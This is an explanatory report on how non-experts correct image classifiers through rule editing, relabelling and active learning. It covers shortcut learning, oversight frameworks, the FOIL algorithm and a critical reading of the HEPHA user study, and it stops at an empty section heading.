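# How non-experts correct image classifiers: user studies of rule editing and active learning

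## What it means for a person to correct a classifier

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dog or cat, healthy eye or diseased eye, or one of four kinds of forest. Developers gather images, people label each one with its correct class, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Nobody writes down how the model should tell the classes apart. For a new image, the trained model typically outputs a probability for each class, and the most probable class is its prediction. Developers measure the model's accuracy as the share of images it classifies correctly in a holdout set, a batch of labelled images that they kept out of training.

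Training favours any feature that predicts the label in the training images, even if it has nothing to do with the class. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) give the example of cows and camels in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and the camels on sand, a classifier can tell them apart by the ground without using the animal's shape. A feature like this is called a shortcut, and it fails when the background changes, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach.

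Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would therefore classify 95 per cent of the training images correctly. Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard neural network on this set and measured 93.6 per cent accuracy on test images, but only 74.9 per cent in the worst of the four groups. When they retrained the network without the 240 mismatched images, overall accuracy fell to 68.4 per cent and accuracy in the worst group to 33.4 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without those images, the bird and the background predict the training labels equally well, so the labels don't favour a model that uses the bird over one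 that uses the background.

Larger models have the problem too. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two general-purpose models that match images with text, without training them on Waterbirds. Average accuracy was 74.5 per cent for CLIP and 72.4 per cent for SigLIP 2, but both got only about 51 per cent in their worst group. Roder and Schweighofer instructed Qwen3-VL, which accepts written instructions along with images, to ignore the background, and it still scored 70.6 per cent in the worst group against 86.5 per cent overall. *HSFM* (2026), a method for making classifiers robust to shortcuts, is based on the more hopeful premise that the network has often learned useful features of the bird and that the fault lies in the decision rule that uses them. If that is right, somebody could repair such a classifier by changing the decision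 rule, without teaching the network new features.

A small example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of forests and labels any image with a bush "boreal forest", the cold conifer forest of the far north. The example comes from *HEPHA* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a labelling tool of the same name with an invented scenario. A fictional ecologist labels one photograph for each of four forest types, and the tool derives the bush rule from those four images. Now suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of 200 test photographs show boreal forest, and that 90 of those and 10 of the others contain a bush. The rule gets 180 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 90 per cent. It gets all 10 boreal photographs without a bush wrong, and all 10 non-boreal photographs with one.

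### Four steps of oversight

To correct a classifier, a person has to inspect it, judge whether it is wrong, change it, and check the change. These steps resemble the loop that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes for human oversight in general, in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and continue monitoring. Checking is a separate step because corrections can backfire. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of how people debug language-processing models, warns of "local decision pitfalls", in which fixes that each improve a single prediction together make the model worse.

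Any of the steps can fail even when the others go well. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. If the forest tool shows only photographs and their predicted classes, a careful user will see that some predictions are wrong but may never learn that bushes are the reason. If it shows the rule, the user can see the reason but still has to know that bushes grow in other forests. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) treat explanations as the link between inspecting a model and changing it, since people who understand a model can then give it feedback.

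Understanding a classifier is of little use, though, without the power to act on that understanding. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only if they have enough causal power over the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and intend to reduce the risk. They warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. A rule editor could be a pseudo-option if the next round of training restored a deleted rule without the user's knowledge.

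The two frameworks define oversight differently. Sterz and colleagues include reversing faulty decisions and adjusting parameters but leave out engineering decisions. Gaube and colleagues include retraining and redesign. They separate real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a system designer monitors performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. By this definition, rule editing and active learning give ordinary users part of the designer's job. The wider definition is more useful here because a person who can only override outputs cannot remove the bush rule.

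### Four ways to correct the same mistake

Under the heading "boreal forest", the user of the forest classifier finds a photograph of a rainforest with a bush in it. The user might respond in four different ways, some of which look alike on the screen.

Relabelling means giving the photograph its right class and adding it to the training set, after which the system trains again. The correction is model-wide because the retrained model treats all future images differently, but the user does not directly control how. The new label is evidence against the bush rule, but whether it outweighs the evidence for the rule depends on the learning method and on how many other exceptions the training set holds. In Waterbirds, 240 exceptions among 4,795 images made a large difference, while another thousand landbirds on land would presumably have made very little.

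Overriding is a one-case correction that replaces a single prediction and leaves the model as it was. The rainforest photograph now has the right class, but the next rainforest with a bush will still get the wrong one. The user may do exactly the same thing when relabelling, clicking and choosing a new class, but in relabelling the system feeds the answer back into training. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) makes the same point about segmentation, the task of outlining objects in an image: a single mark from a user may improve the current outline, train the model for later images, or do both. Checking whether the model's parameters changed is not enough to tell these effects apart. Sporring describes a medical tool, BIFSeg, that adjusts its network to the image at hand, which may not help with later images.

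A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts human-readable features, called concepts, and then predicts the class from them. A user can correct a concept for a single image. For example, if the model mistakes a fern for a bush, the user can switch the "bush" concept from "present" to "absent", and the model recomputes the class. This correction also applies to only one case, and it fixes a wrong observation without changing the rules that link concepts to classes. If the bush is really there but the predicted class is wrong, the user can correct the prediction only by entering a false value.

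The last option is to change a rule or a concept for all images. In the scenario from Zhou and colleagues, the ecologist opens the boreal rule, replaces "has bush" with "has rock", and adds a condition that excludes images with a pool of water. In a model built on concepts, the equivalent is to remove "bush" altogether. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports a study in which participants reviewed the concepts a model had learned and flagged the misleading ones for it to unlearn. A change like this corrects the fault directly, but it also affects thousands of images that the user has never looked at, including some that the model classified correctly because of the bush. In the example with 200 photographs, deleting the rule without a good replacement would lose 90 correct boreal predictions to fix 10 wrong ones.

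| Correction | What the person inspects and judges | What changes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling images | Single predictions | All future images, indirectly, after retraining | Accuracy on a holdout set |
| Overriding a prediction | A single prediction | This image only | Nothing further to check |
| Correcting a concept for one image | A prediction and the concepts behind it | This image only | The recomputed prediction |
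| Changing a rule or concept for all images | The rule or list of concepts | All future images, directly | Accuracy on a holdout set, group by group |

### Letting the system choose what to label

Relabelling as described so far depends on the user happening to find informative mistakes. In active learning, as *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes it, the system instead picks examples from a pool of unlabelled ones and requests a label for each. The paper reports that this method has reached a target accuracy with fewer labels in tasks such as text classification and object recognition.

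A common way of picking is uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples where the model is least sure. With two classes this is very simple. Let p(x) be the predicted probability that image x is boreal. A value of 1 means certainly boreal, 0 means certainly not, and 0.5 means that the model cannot separate the two. The system therefore requests a label for the image with the smallest distance |p(x) − 0.5|. Here are five unlabelled photographs with invented probabilities:

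| Image | Content | p(x) | Distance from 0.5 | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rainforest with a large bush | 0.97 | 0.47 | 5 |
| B | Mangrove swamp, no bush | 0.08 | 0.42 | 4 |
| C | Spruces, bush half out of frame | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 |
| D | Pines in fog | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2 |
| E | Birches with a low shrub | 0.74 | 0.24 | 3 |

If the user has time for two labels, the system presents C and D. It then retrains with the new labels, recomputes the probabilities of A, B and E, and forms a new queue. Entropy, the usual mathematical measure of uncertainty, gives the same order as the original queue. It is about 0.99 bits for C and 0.19 bits for A, and the maximum for two classes is 1 bit.

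Image A is the only one of the five photographs that plainly contradicts the bush rule, but it comes last because the shortcut gives the model high confidence in a wrong answer. Labels for C and D may weaken the rule during retraining and so bring A forward, but the method doesn't guarantee this. With a pool of thousands and a user who labels forty images, A may never come up. Uncertainty sampling helps with the inspection step by directing the user to images on which the model has low confidence, which are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

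The method also assumes an oracle, somebody who answers every question correctly and never tires. Researchers often test correction methods under this assumption by having a program supply the true label instead of a person. These simulations show what a method can do with perfect answers, but they leave out mistakes, boredom and misunderstanding, which are most of what a study with people is meant to examine.

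### How studies measure a correction

Two of the usual measures describe the corrected classifier. Accuracy is the share of holdout images that it gets right. Worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy in any group of images, where the tester normally groups the images by class and by the suspected shortcut. For the bush classifier, the four groups are boreal forests with a bush (100 per cent), boreal forests without (0), other forests with a bush (0) and other forests without (100). Its accuracy is 90 per cent and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Somebody has to suspect a shortcut, such as bushes, before the tester can group images by it.

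Other measures concern the effort a correction takes. Studies count minutes and labels, which Sporring insists are not interchangeable. For example, ten users tried two versions of the learning algorithm in Crayons, an early tool for teaching a pixel classifier by painting on images. They reached the target in three to four minutes on average with the version whose individual updates were slower, and in more than ten minutes with the version that updated faster, so timing only the updates would have led to the wrong choice of algorithm. Label counts can also mislead, because they leave out the time people spend looking, thinking, or editing a rule.

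Many studies use the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload, to measure felt effort. Zhou and colleagues used five of its items: mental demand, hurry, effort, frustration, and how well participants thought they had done. Perceived control is how much people say they can influence the model, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A study has to measure separately whether the model changed as the person wanted, because someone who presses a pseudo-option that has no effect on the model may well report feeling in control.

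Studies that compare tools use one of two designs. In a within-subjects study, every participant uses every tool, so each person serves as their own comparison and a few very quick or very careful people cannot skew the result towards one tool. This allows small samples; Zhou and colleagues had 16 participants. However, people learn and tire, which can help or hurt their results with whichever tool they use second, so Zhou and colleagues randomised the order. Sporring notes a comparison of two ways of annotating images for RootPainter, a tool that learns from users' corrections, in which the corrective method always came first, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from any effect of practice or fatigue. A between-subjects study avoids this problem by giving each tool to a different group, but it needs many more participants because differences between people add noise to the difference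 between the tools.

### Who counts as a non-expert

In this literature, "non-expert" can mean someone who lacks knowledge of the domain (birds, eye disease, forests), cannot program, or knows nothing about machine learning, and a person can be a non-expert in one sense but not another. Amershi and colleagues focus mostly on users who know their domain well but have no training in machine learning. By contrast, the participants of Zhou and colleagues were not experts in birds or glaucoma, but nine of the 16 had majored in computer science or data science, 12 had at least a year of programming experience, and eight had some experience with machine learning. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence about people without domain knowledge than about people who have never encountered the logical operators AND, OR and NOT.

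Domain knowledge also depends on the task. Nearly everyone is an expert at telling a kitchen from a bedroom. People without expertise often influence a classifier before anyone corrects it. In the bird dataset used in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), each annotation of a feature such as belly colour came from a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous.

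### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the legal standard for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, says developers must design these systems to be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and intervene in the operation or stop the system. The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026, kept the wording of Article 14 but set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric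 identification, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I. Under Article 26, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, which would exclude many participants in user studies. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to inspect the system, judge its output and correct individual cases, but not that they be able to edit or retrain the model.

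## How a system learns rules from images that a person can edit

An ordinary neural network has no rules that a person could read and edit. Its output depends on thousands or millions of numbers, and no single number represents a property such as "has a bush". Systems that support rule editing therefore use a neural network to find the objects in a picture and a short logical formula to choose the class from the list of objects. The user edits only the formula.

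Earlier tools let people create rules for images without letting them read the result. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) presented an image search program whose users picked positive and negative examples of an idea such as "product photo". The program used these to learn how much weight to give colour, shape and texture, and ranked new pictures by their distance from the examples. In one task, participants took a little over two minutes and about 24 examples to create a rule, and the average rule moved the pictures they wanted up 214 places in a list of about a thousand. But the rules consisted of weights, and Fogarty and colleagues thought it inappropriate to ask users to adjust them. Some participants built a good visual rule and then tried to narrow its meaning with further examples. The ranking changed in ways they found unpredictable, and all they could do was add more examples.

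### From a photograph to a list of facts

RAPID, a 2023 system for tasks with fewer than 100 labelled images, learns rules written in readable logic. HEPHA uses the same learning algorithm and adds an interface that lets people without programming skills read and change the rules.

Before any learning starts, the user decides which predicates might matter and chooses a pretrained vision model that can detect them. For everyday scenes, Zhou and colleagues used Grounding DINO, a general-purpose object detector; for eye images, they used a model that outlines anatomical structures. The vision model processes each image once, and its output becomes a list of predicates such as "contains a table", "a person overlaps a microphone" or "contains more than eight folding chairs". The rule learner then works only with these lists, not the pixels.

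The user then labels a handful of images, and the system learns one rule for each class. Every rule has the same shape, an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Each group of predicates joined by AND is a clause, and an image belongs to the class if it satisfies at least one clause. One of HEPHA's rules for conference rooms has three:

- contains a table AND does NOT contain a cabinet, OR
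- contains a person AND contains a microphone AND the two overlap, OR
- contains more than eight folding chairs.

The system applies the rules to the remaining images and displays the labels next to the rules that produced them. The user can edit a rule, label more images, or both, and then start another round of learning, which takes about 45 seconds.

### How FOIL builds a rule

Both systems learn rules with FOIL, the First-Order Inductive Learner, which Quinlan introduced in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990). To learn the rule for conference rooms, FOIL treats labelled conference rooms as positive images and all other labelled images as negative. It starts with an empty clause, which every image satisfies, and adds one predicate at a time until no negative image satisfies the clause. It then sets aside the positive images that satisfy the clause and builds another clause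 for the rest. The rule is complete when every positive image satisfies at least one clause.

At each step FOIL adds the predicate with the highest gain. Let p₀ and n₀ be the numbers of positive and negative images that satisfy the clause so far, and p₁ and n₁ the numbers that still satisfy it after the addition of predicate L. For simple true-or-false predicates, Mooney, in *Rule Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula as

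Gain(L) = p₁ × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

The bracket measures how much the share of positive images has risen, with a doubling counted as one bit. Multiplying by p₁ favours predicates that keep many positive images over purer ones that keep only a few.

In an invented example, the user has labelled four conference rooms and six other rooms. All four conference rooms contain a table, and so do two of the others, both kitchens. Adding "has table" raises the share of positives from 4/10 to 4/6, so the gain is 4 × (log₂(4/6) − log₂(4/10)) = 4 × (−0.585 + 1.322), or about 2.95 bits. The table of gains compares this with three other candidates. Its last column gives the gains after the user labels one more image, a kitchen with a table and chairs but no cabinet or projector.

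| Predicate | True in conference rooms (of 4) | True in other rooms (of 6) | Gain, 10 images | Gain, 11 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has table | 4 | 2 | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Has projector | 2 | 0 | 2.64 | 2.92 |
| NOT has cabinet | 4 | 3 | 2.06 | 1.84 |
| Has chair | 4 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.16 |

With ten images, FOIL chooses "has table" over "has projector", even though "has projector" never matches a wrong room. Two kitchens still satisfy the clause, so FOIL has to add another condition. If both kitchens have cabinets and none of the conference rooms do, "NOT has cabinet" excludes the kitchens and keeps all the conference rooms, with a gain of 4 × (log₂(4/4) − log₂(4/6)), or about 2.34 bits. The finished rule is "has table AND NOT has cabinet", the same as the first clause of HEPHA's rule.

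With the eleventh image, "has projector" scores highest. It excludes every room that isn't a conference room, so it forms a complete clause by itself. FOIL then must find a different clause for the two conference rooms that have no projector. One extra label has changed the whole rule, starting with its first predicate. The user who added it only meant that the picture shows a kitchen, and could hardly have foreseen this effect.

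### Why the first rules are often poor

Zhou and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method can infer a rule from as few as five images. Quinlan, however, described the gain as essentially a statistical measure and warned that with few examples, helpful clues become hard to tell from random variation.

In the forest example, with one labelled photograph for each of the four forest types, the boreal rule has one positive image and three negatives. Any predicate that is true of the boreal photograph alone gains 1 × (log₂(1) − log₂(1/4)) = 2 bits, the highest possible value. If that photograph shows a bush, a rock and some snow, and the other three show none of these, all three predicates tie. The labels give no reason to prefer snow, which is a mark of boreal forest, to a bush, which is not. FOIL can nearly always produce a rule from so few images, but it is partly luck which of the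 many fitting rules it produces.

FOIL also stops as soon as a description separates the examples it has. Quinlan gave it four structures made of blocks, two of them arches. It learned that in an arch one block stands to the left of another, the left block supports the top piece, and the two uprights do not touch. The rule doesn't require the right block to support anything, because the examples included no failed arch in which the right block supported nothing. A shortcut by definition separates the training images, so a learner that stops at the simplest description that separates them will often find one.

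FOIL also does not undo its choices. Quinlan constructed a small case in which three candidates have identical gains but only one leads to a usable rule. FOIL takes the first, reaches a dead end and fails. Quinlan suggested keeping several partial rules at once, or returning after a failure to the last choice where the gains were nearly equal.

With more examples and reliable predicates, the method can be very accurate. Quinlan tested it on chess endgames, where it had to learn which positions are illegal from the rows and columns of three pieces. The rules of chess determined the labels, so there were no human labelling errors. Rules learned from 100 positions classified 92.5 per cent of 10,000 new positions correctly on average, and rules learned from 1,000 positions classified 99.4 per cent correctly. Photographs don't come with such exact coordinates, and HEPHA is meant to need only dozens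 of labels from its users.

Labels from non-experts will also include mistakes, which are a problem for a learner that has to fit every example. A single kitchen mislabelled as a conference room forces the basic algorithm to add a clause just for that kitchen. Quinlan's full version guards against this by no longer extending a clause when encoding it would take more bits than listing the examples it covers. It accepts an imperfect clause that is at least 85 per cent accurate, and warns the user. Newer learners may not have kept this tolerance for errors. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) trains a neural network on millions of artificial formulas to produce rules for a new domain without retraining. The output is still an OR of ANDs, and the stated goal is still to cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

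Despite these weaknesses, a well-known 1980 experiment recounted by Mooney suggests that learning rules from examples can work better than having people write them. Rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases took 45 hours of consultation with experts to write, and they ranked the right disease first in 71.8 per cent of test cases. Rules that a program learned from 290 examples did so in 97.6 per cent. The comparison favours the program, because the experimenters chose the 290 examples as the best and most diverse. Still, people often know more than they can put into words, and correcting a draft is easier than writing one from scratch. HEPHA relies on this by having the machine write the first version of each rule.

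### What happens to an edit when the system learns again

HEPHA displays each rule as a stack of draggable coloured blocks, one for each predicate. An edit changes the labels that the current rules assign. The operation the user chose determines whether the edit is kept in the next round of learning.

| Operation | Effect on the current rule | Effect on the next round of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Inserts a predicate, a NOT or a new OR clause | No guarantee that it stays, unless the user locks the clause |
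| Edit | Changes a value, such as "bush" to "rock" | No guarantee that it stays, unless the user locks the clause |
| Remove | Deletes a predicate or a whole clause | FOIL may put it back |
| Lock | None | FOIL keeps the clause |
| Ban | Marks the clause as unwanted | FOIL may not use the clause |
| Preview | Applies the rules to all images and recalculates accuracy | None |

Removal is the operation most likely to mislead users. In the example with ten rooms, a user might delete "NOT has cabinet" because some conference rooms have cabinets. If the user then starts another round without adding labels, FOIL computes the same gains from the same ten images and restores the predicate. This comes close to the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warn about. HEPHA lets users prevent this by banning the predicate, but they have to know that "remove" is temporary and that only "ban" lasts.

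A ban applies only to a specific clause, so a user who wants no rule to mention bushes may have to ban "has bush" in one round and "has bush AND has tree" in the next. A locked clause, by contrast, stays in the rule even if later labels contradict it. The user can undo either a ban or a lock, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

The preview lets a person check a change, which is the last of the four steps of oversight. In the forest scenario, the ecologist swaps and adds several predicates, presses the button, and finds that overall accuracy has risen from 47 to 74 per cent. The scenario is invented, so these figures are not evidence of how well editing works. They illustrate the advantage of a quick check, because the ecologist can see the combined effect of the edits before locking any of them.

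### Help with finding the next correction

HEPHA offers three aids to help a user with four rules and a thousand images decide where to start, but each misses something.

One panel shows accuracy for each class on a holdout set, which might contain ten images per class. Low accuracy suggests that the class's rule needs work, but an estimate from ten images is rough. A rule that is right for 80 per cent of all images in its class would score 90 per cent or more over a third of the time, and 70 per cent or less almost a third of the time. A rule can also score high despite being too broad. If every conference room in the holdout set has a table, the rule "has table" scores 100 per cent on that class even if it also matches half the kitchens. One participant in HEPHA's user study realised this unprompted and began searching for wrongly included images whenever a rule's accuracy looked high.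 A user who keeps only the edits that raise the score also gradually fits the rules to the holdout images, which makes the score less informative about new ones.

When the user edits a predicate, a menu lists all the objects that the vision model has found. HEPHA sorts this menu with a version of TF-IDF, a formula that search engines have long used to find the distinctive words in a document. Here images take the place of documents and objects the place of words:

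Importance(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(x, i) × log(N / m(x))]

N is the number of images, f(x, i) is how often object x appears in image i, m(x) is the number of images that contain x, and the sum runs over all images. For example, in a set of 300 indoor photographs, using natural logarithms, walls that appear in every photograph score zero, because log(300/300) = 0. Tables that appear once each in 150 photographs score 0.35, and microphones that appear once each in 30 photographs score 0.23. Folding chairs that appear in 30 photographs, ten per photograph, score 2.30 and go to the top of the menu.

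The ranking saves the user from scrolling past walls. But the formula contains no class labels, so the score doesn't measure whether an object separates one class from another. Folding chairs would score 2.30 whether all 30 photographs were conference rooms or ten each were conference rooms, kitchens and bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues correctly describe a high score as a sign that an object is relevant to some group of images, but that group may not match a class. It could be the photographs with snow on the ground, for example.

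For people who would rather not edit rules, HEPHA suggests images to label. It gives an informativeness score to images that satisfy no rule or several, based on how many rules an image satisfies and how close it comes to satisfying the others. It then groups the highest-scoring images by the predicates they share and suggests the most central image of each group, so that the user does not label many nearly identical images. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method uses conflicts between rules instead of probabilities and selects for variety, but it misses the same mistakes. For example, a rainforest photograph that contains a bush and satisfies only the boreal rule gets no score, so HEPHA does not suggest it.

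### What editing cannot reach

Editing a rule changes how the system combines predicates, but not whether it evaluates each predicate correctly. If the vision model overlooks one cabinet in ten, the clause "has table AND NOT has cabinet" will accept one in ten of the kitchens that have both, and no rewording of that clause will help. A user who finds a kitchen with a visible cabinet under "conference room" may wrongly blame the rule. HEPHA lets users view the objects that the model detected in each image, so a careful user can trace the error to the model. Correcting the detection errors themselves requires a better vision model, and most non-experts lack the skills to choose or train one. They can instead add a predicate such as "NOT has oven" to exclude the misclassified kitchens. This may well work, but the rule then reflects the detector's weaknesses as well as the features of conference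 rooms.

A missing predicate causes a different kind of failure. Quinlan tested FOIL on Eleusis, a card game in which players guess the dealer's secret rule from which cards are accepted and rejected. In one game, runs of a colour had to have an odd length, and a male card could not lie next to a female one. FOIL had predicates for suit, rank, colour and length, but not for the sex of the figures on the cards. Using the predicates it had, it instead learned a rule about odd runs that end in an odd card, which was wrong but fitted all but one of the accepted cards. Nothing in the output showed that a predicate was missing, so a person reading such a rule has to think of the missing idea unaided. One participant in HEPHA's user study had this problem and wanted the tool to explain why a rule failed to cover an image, to work out which predicates were missing.

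FOIL cannot invent predicates, and researchers are still working on systems that can. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, describe inventing them automatically from images as a challenge. Their system groups similar-looking objects, learns a rule with unnamed placeholders for predicates, and then uses a language model that accepts images to name the placeholders. It performed well on Kandinsky patterns, which are artificial pictures made of simple coloured shapes. If the approach carries over to photographs, users will no longer be limited to a fixed vocabulary, but they will need the generated names to be accurate. A person who edits a predicate called "is next to" has to trust that it detects objects that are next to each other.

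The AND/OR format is less limited than it looks, because any combination of AND, OR and NOT, however deeply nested, can be rewritten as an OR of ANDs. One of HEPHA's participants found the rules too simple and wished for nested logic, such as "if A is true, then B or C must be true, but not both". The existing format can already express this as NOT A, OR (B AND NOT C), OR (C AND NOT B). Quinlan names a more fundamental gap, which is that FOIL's language has no general way to state that something holds for all objects, for example that every chair faces the screen. That condition could still be written as NOT "contains a chair that faces away from the screen" if the system had such a predicate, so the difficulty is again one of vocabulary.

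The more practical obstacle is that rules can become very long. Experts often weigh evidence, and a birdwatcher might accept an identification if at least five of ten field marks are present. Writing this as an OR of ANDs takes 252 clauses, one for each possible set of five marks. Zhou and colleagues kept to the simple format because more complex rules would be harder for users to understand and change, but nobody will check a 252-clause rule block by block.

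## An experiment comparing rule editing with labelling on images

Zhou and colleagues tested HEPHA with 16 people recruited through university mailing lists and research groups. The participants sorted images into classes with three tools. The first was the full version of HEPHA, in which people can label images, edit the rules, or do both. The second was HEPHA without the editing features, so participants could only label images, with suggestions from HEPHA about which to label next. The third replaced the rule learner with ResNet18, an 18-layer neural network that learns to classify images directly from their pixels. With this tool, participants could label images and correct wrong predictions, after which the network retrained, but they had no rules to read or edit.

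The bird and eye tasks called for specialised knowledge, while the occupation and room tasks did not:

| Task | Images | Classes | Accuracy from always choosing the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 400 | Bay-breasted, cerulean, magnolia and prothonotary warblers, 100 each | 25% |
| Eyes | 305 | 189 normal, 116 with glaucoma | 62% |
| Occupations | 300 | Chefs, farmers and teachers, 100 each | 33% |
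| Rooms | 300 | Conference rooms, kitchens and bedrooms, 100 each | 33% |

Each participant did three of the four tasks, chosen at random, and the researchers also randomised the order of tasks and tools. The sessions took place over Zoom and began with 15 minutes of training on all three tools. Participants then had up to 20 minutes for each task and explained their thinking aloud as they worked. They could stop a task early only if their classifier passed 60 per cent accuracy. That is a reasonable bar for the birds, where guessing gives 25 per cent, but on the full set of eye images a classifier could pass it by labelling every eye normal.

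None of the participants had labelled images before, and none was an ornithologist or an eye doctor. They relied on a tutorial for the specialised tasks. Nine had majored in computer or data science, while four had studied education, two statistics and one psychology. Ten had programmed for at least three years, and four had little or no programming experience.

### Accuracy, time and labels

HEPHA produced the most accurate classifiers in all four tasks. The table gives averages for each pair of tasks. The accuracies for the other two tools are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting each tool's average gap from HEPHA's score.

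| | Birds and eyes | Occupations and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with HEPHA | Over 87% | Over 91% |
| Accuracy without editing | About 78% | About 82% |
| Accuracy with ResNet18 | About 45% | About 51% |
| HEPHA's time compared with no editing | 5 to 6 minutes longer | Within 1.5 minutes |
| HEPHA's time compared with ResNet18 | 3 to 7 minutes shorter | 5 to 6 minutes shorter |

HEPHA users took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the task. They finished sooner than ResNet18 users mostly because of the stopping rule. With average accuracies of about 45 and 51 per cent, many ResNet18 users never passed 60 per cent and so had to use the full 20 minutes, as Zhou and colleagues also suggest. The times therefore add little to the accuracy results and are weak evidence of how fast people work with ResNet18.

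On birds and eyes, people took five or six minutes longer with HEPHA than with the no-editing version, and accuracy was about nine points higher. Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra time partly to people exploring the editor, which one participant called fun, and partly to the work of turning what they had learned in the tutorial into rules. On sets of 305 and 400 images, nine points are 27 and 36 images, so each extra correct image took roughly ten seconds. A person who knew which images were wrong could fix them by hand about as quickly. Editing is more useful on larger collections, because the same few minutes of editing could improve the labels on 10,000 images, where nine points would be 900 images.

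Editing saved few labels. Zhou and colleagues recorded what share of the dataset each participant had labelled when accuracy peaked. HEPHA users had labelled 11 percentage points less of the bird set than users of the no-editing version (about 44 images), but 6 points more of the eye set (about 18 images). The overall saving was 2.5 points. Users of both HEPHA versions had labelled 16 to 19.5 points less than ResNet18 users, though here too the stopping rule kept ResNet18 users labelling.

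### How much of the difference comes from editing

Across all tasks, HEPHA beat ResNet18 by 41 points. The version without editing beat it by 31.7 points, so more than three quarters of the gap did not come from editing. Users of that version labelled images, as ResNet18's users did, but their tool started with a vision model that had already learned from other data to find the relevant parts of a picture.

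The eye task is to detect glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. One of its main signs is that the cup, a pale hollow in the middle of the nerve's visible end, takes up more of the disc around it. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), who developed RAPID, print a rule for glaucoma with one condition, that the ratio of cup area to disc area exceeds 0.3089. Once a vision model has outlined both structures, the rule learner only needs to find a cut-off for one number. ResNet18 has a much harder task, because it has to learn from a limited number of labelled photographs that the cup matters at all.

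ResNet18 was also a weak baseline in this experiment. It averaged only about 45 per cent accuracy over the bird and eye tasks, while always choosing the most common class would average about 43 per cent. Zhou and colleagues cite ResNet18's accuracy of 71.37 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but do not say whether their own network was pretrained on it or trained from scratch. Pretraining usually reduces the number of labels that a network needs for a new task, so the 40-point gap does not show how HEPHA would compare with a pretrained network.

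Comparing HEPHA with its no-editing version tests the value of editing. The two share the vision model, the FOIL algorithm and the method of suggesting images, so none of these can explain why HEPHA was 9 to 10 points more accurate. But on birds and eyes, HEPHA users worked for longer, and users of the no-editing version might have caught up if they had spent another five minutes labelling. The results on occupations and rooms are better evidence, because people spent about the same time with both tools and the gap was still 9.6 points.

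Zhou and colleagues describe the no-editing version as HEPHA without the rule-editing features but don't specify whether its users could still read the rules. If they could not, some of the gain may come from seeing the rules rather than changing them. A person who can read that the rule for conference rooms is "has table" knows to look for kitchens with tables and label them, even if they can't edit the rule.

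### Editing first, then labelling

HEPHA users could correct the rules by editing them or by labelling more images, and they often did both. After the first round of learning, they usually began by editing. When accuracy stopped rising, they locked the clauses they had edited, then labelled more images, from which FOIL learned further clauses. One participant said that a combination of generating and editing rules usually worked best. Another mostly labelled the images that HEPHA suggested and found the improvement steady.

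This order makes sense given how FOIL works. Suppose a user has edited the rule for conference rooms to "has table AND NOT has cabinet" and locked it. The user knows that the rule misses some conference rooms but can't think what they have in common. If the user labels a few of them, FOIL has positive images that the locked clause does not cover and can build a new clause for them, perhaps about folding chairs.

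Participants also found ways to work out what to edit. Before changing a rule, one participant looked at which objects the vision model had found in the images. Another tested each idea immediately with the preview button and found that this made the work easier. By contrast, a participant who used ResNet18 on the eye images did not know how to proceed because the tool gave so little explanation of its labels.

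Because people who could edit rules also labelled images, the experiment compares labelling plus editing with labelling alone. It can show that an editor is a useful addition, but not that a person who only edits would do better than one who only labels. Zhou and colleagues go beyond this comparison when they suggest that direct editing could be more effective than labelling additional images. To test that, they would have needed a tool that let people edit rules but not add labels after the first few.

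### How certain the accuracy result is

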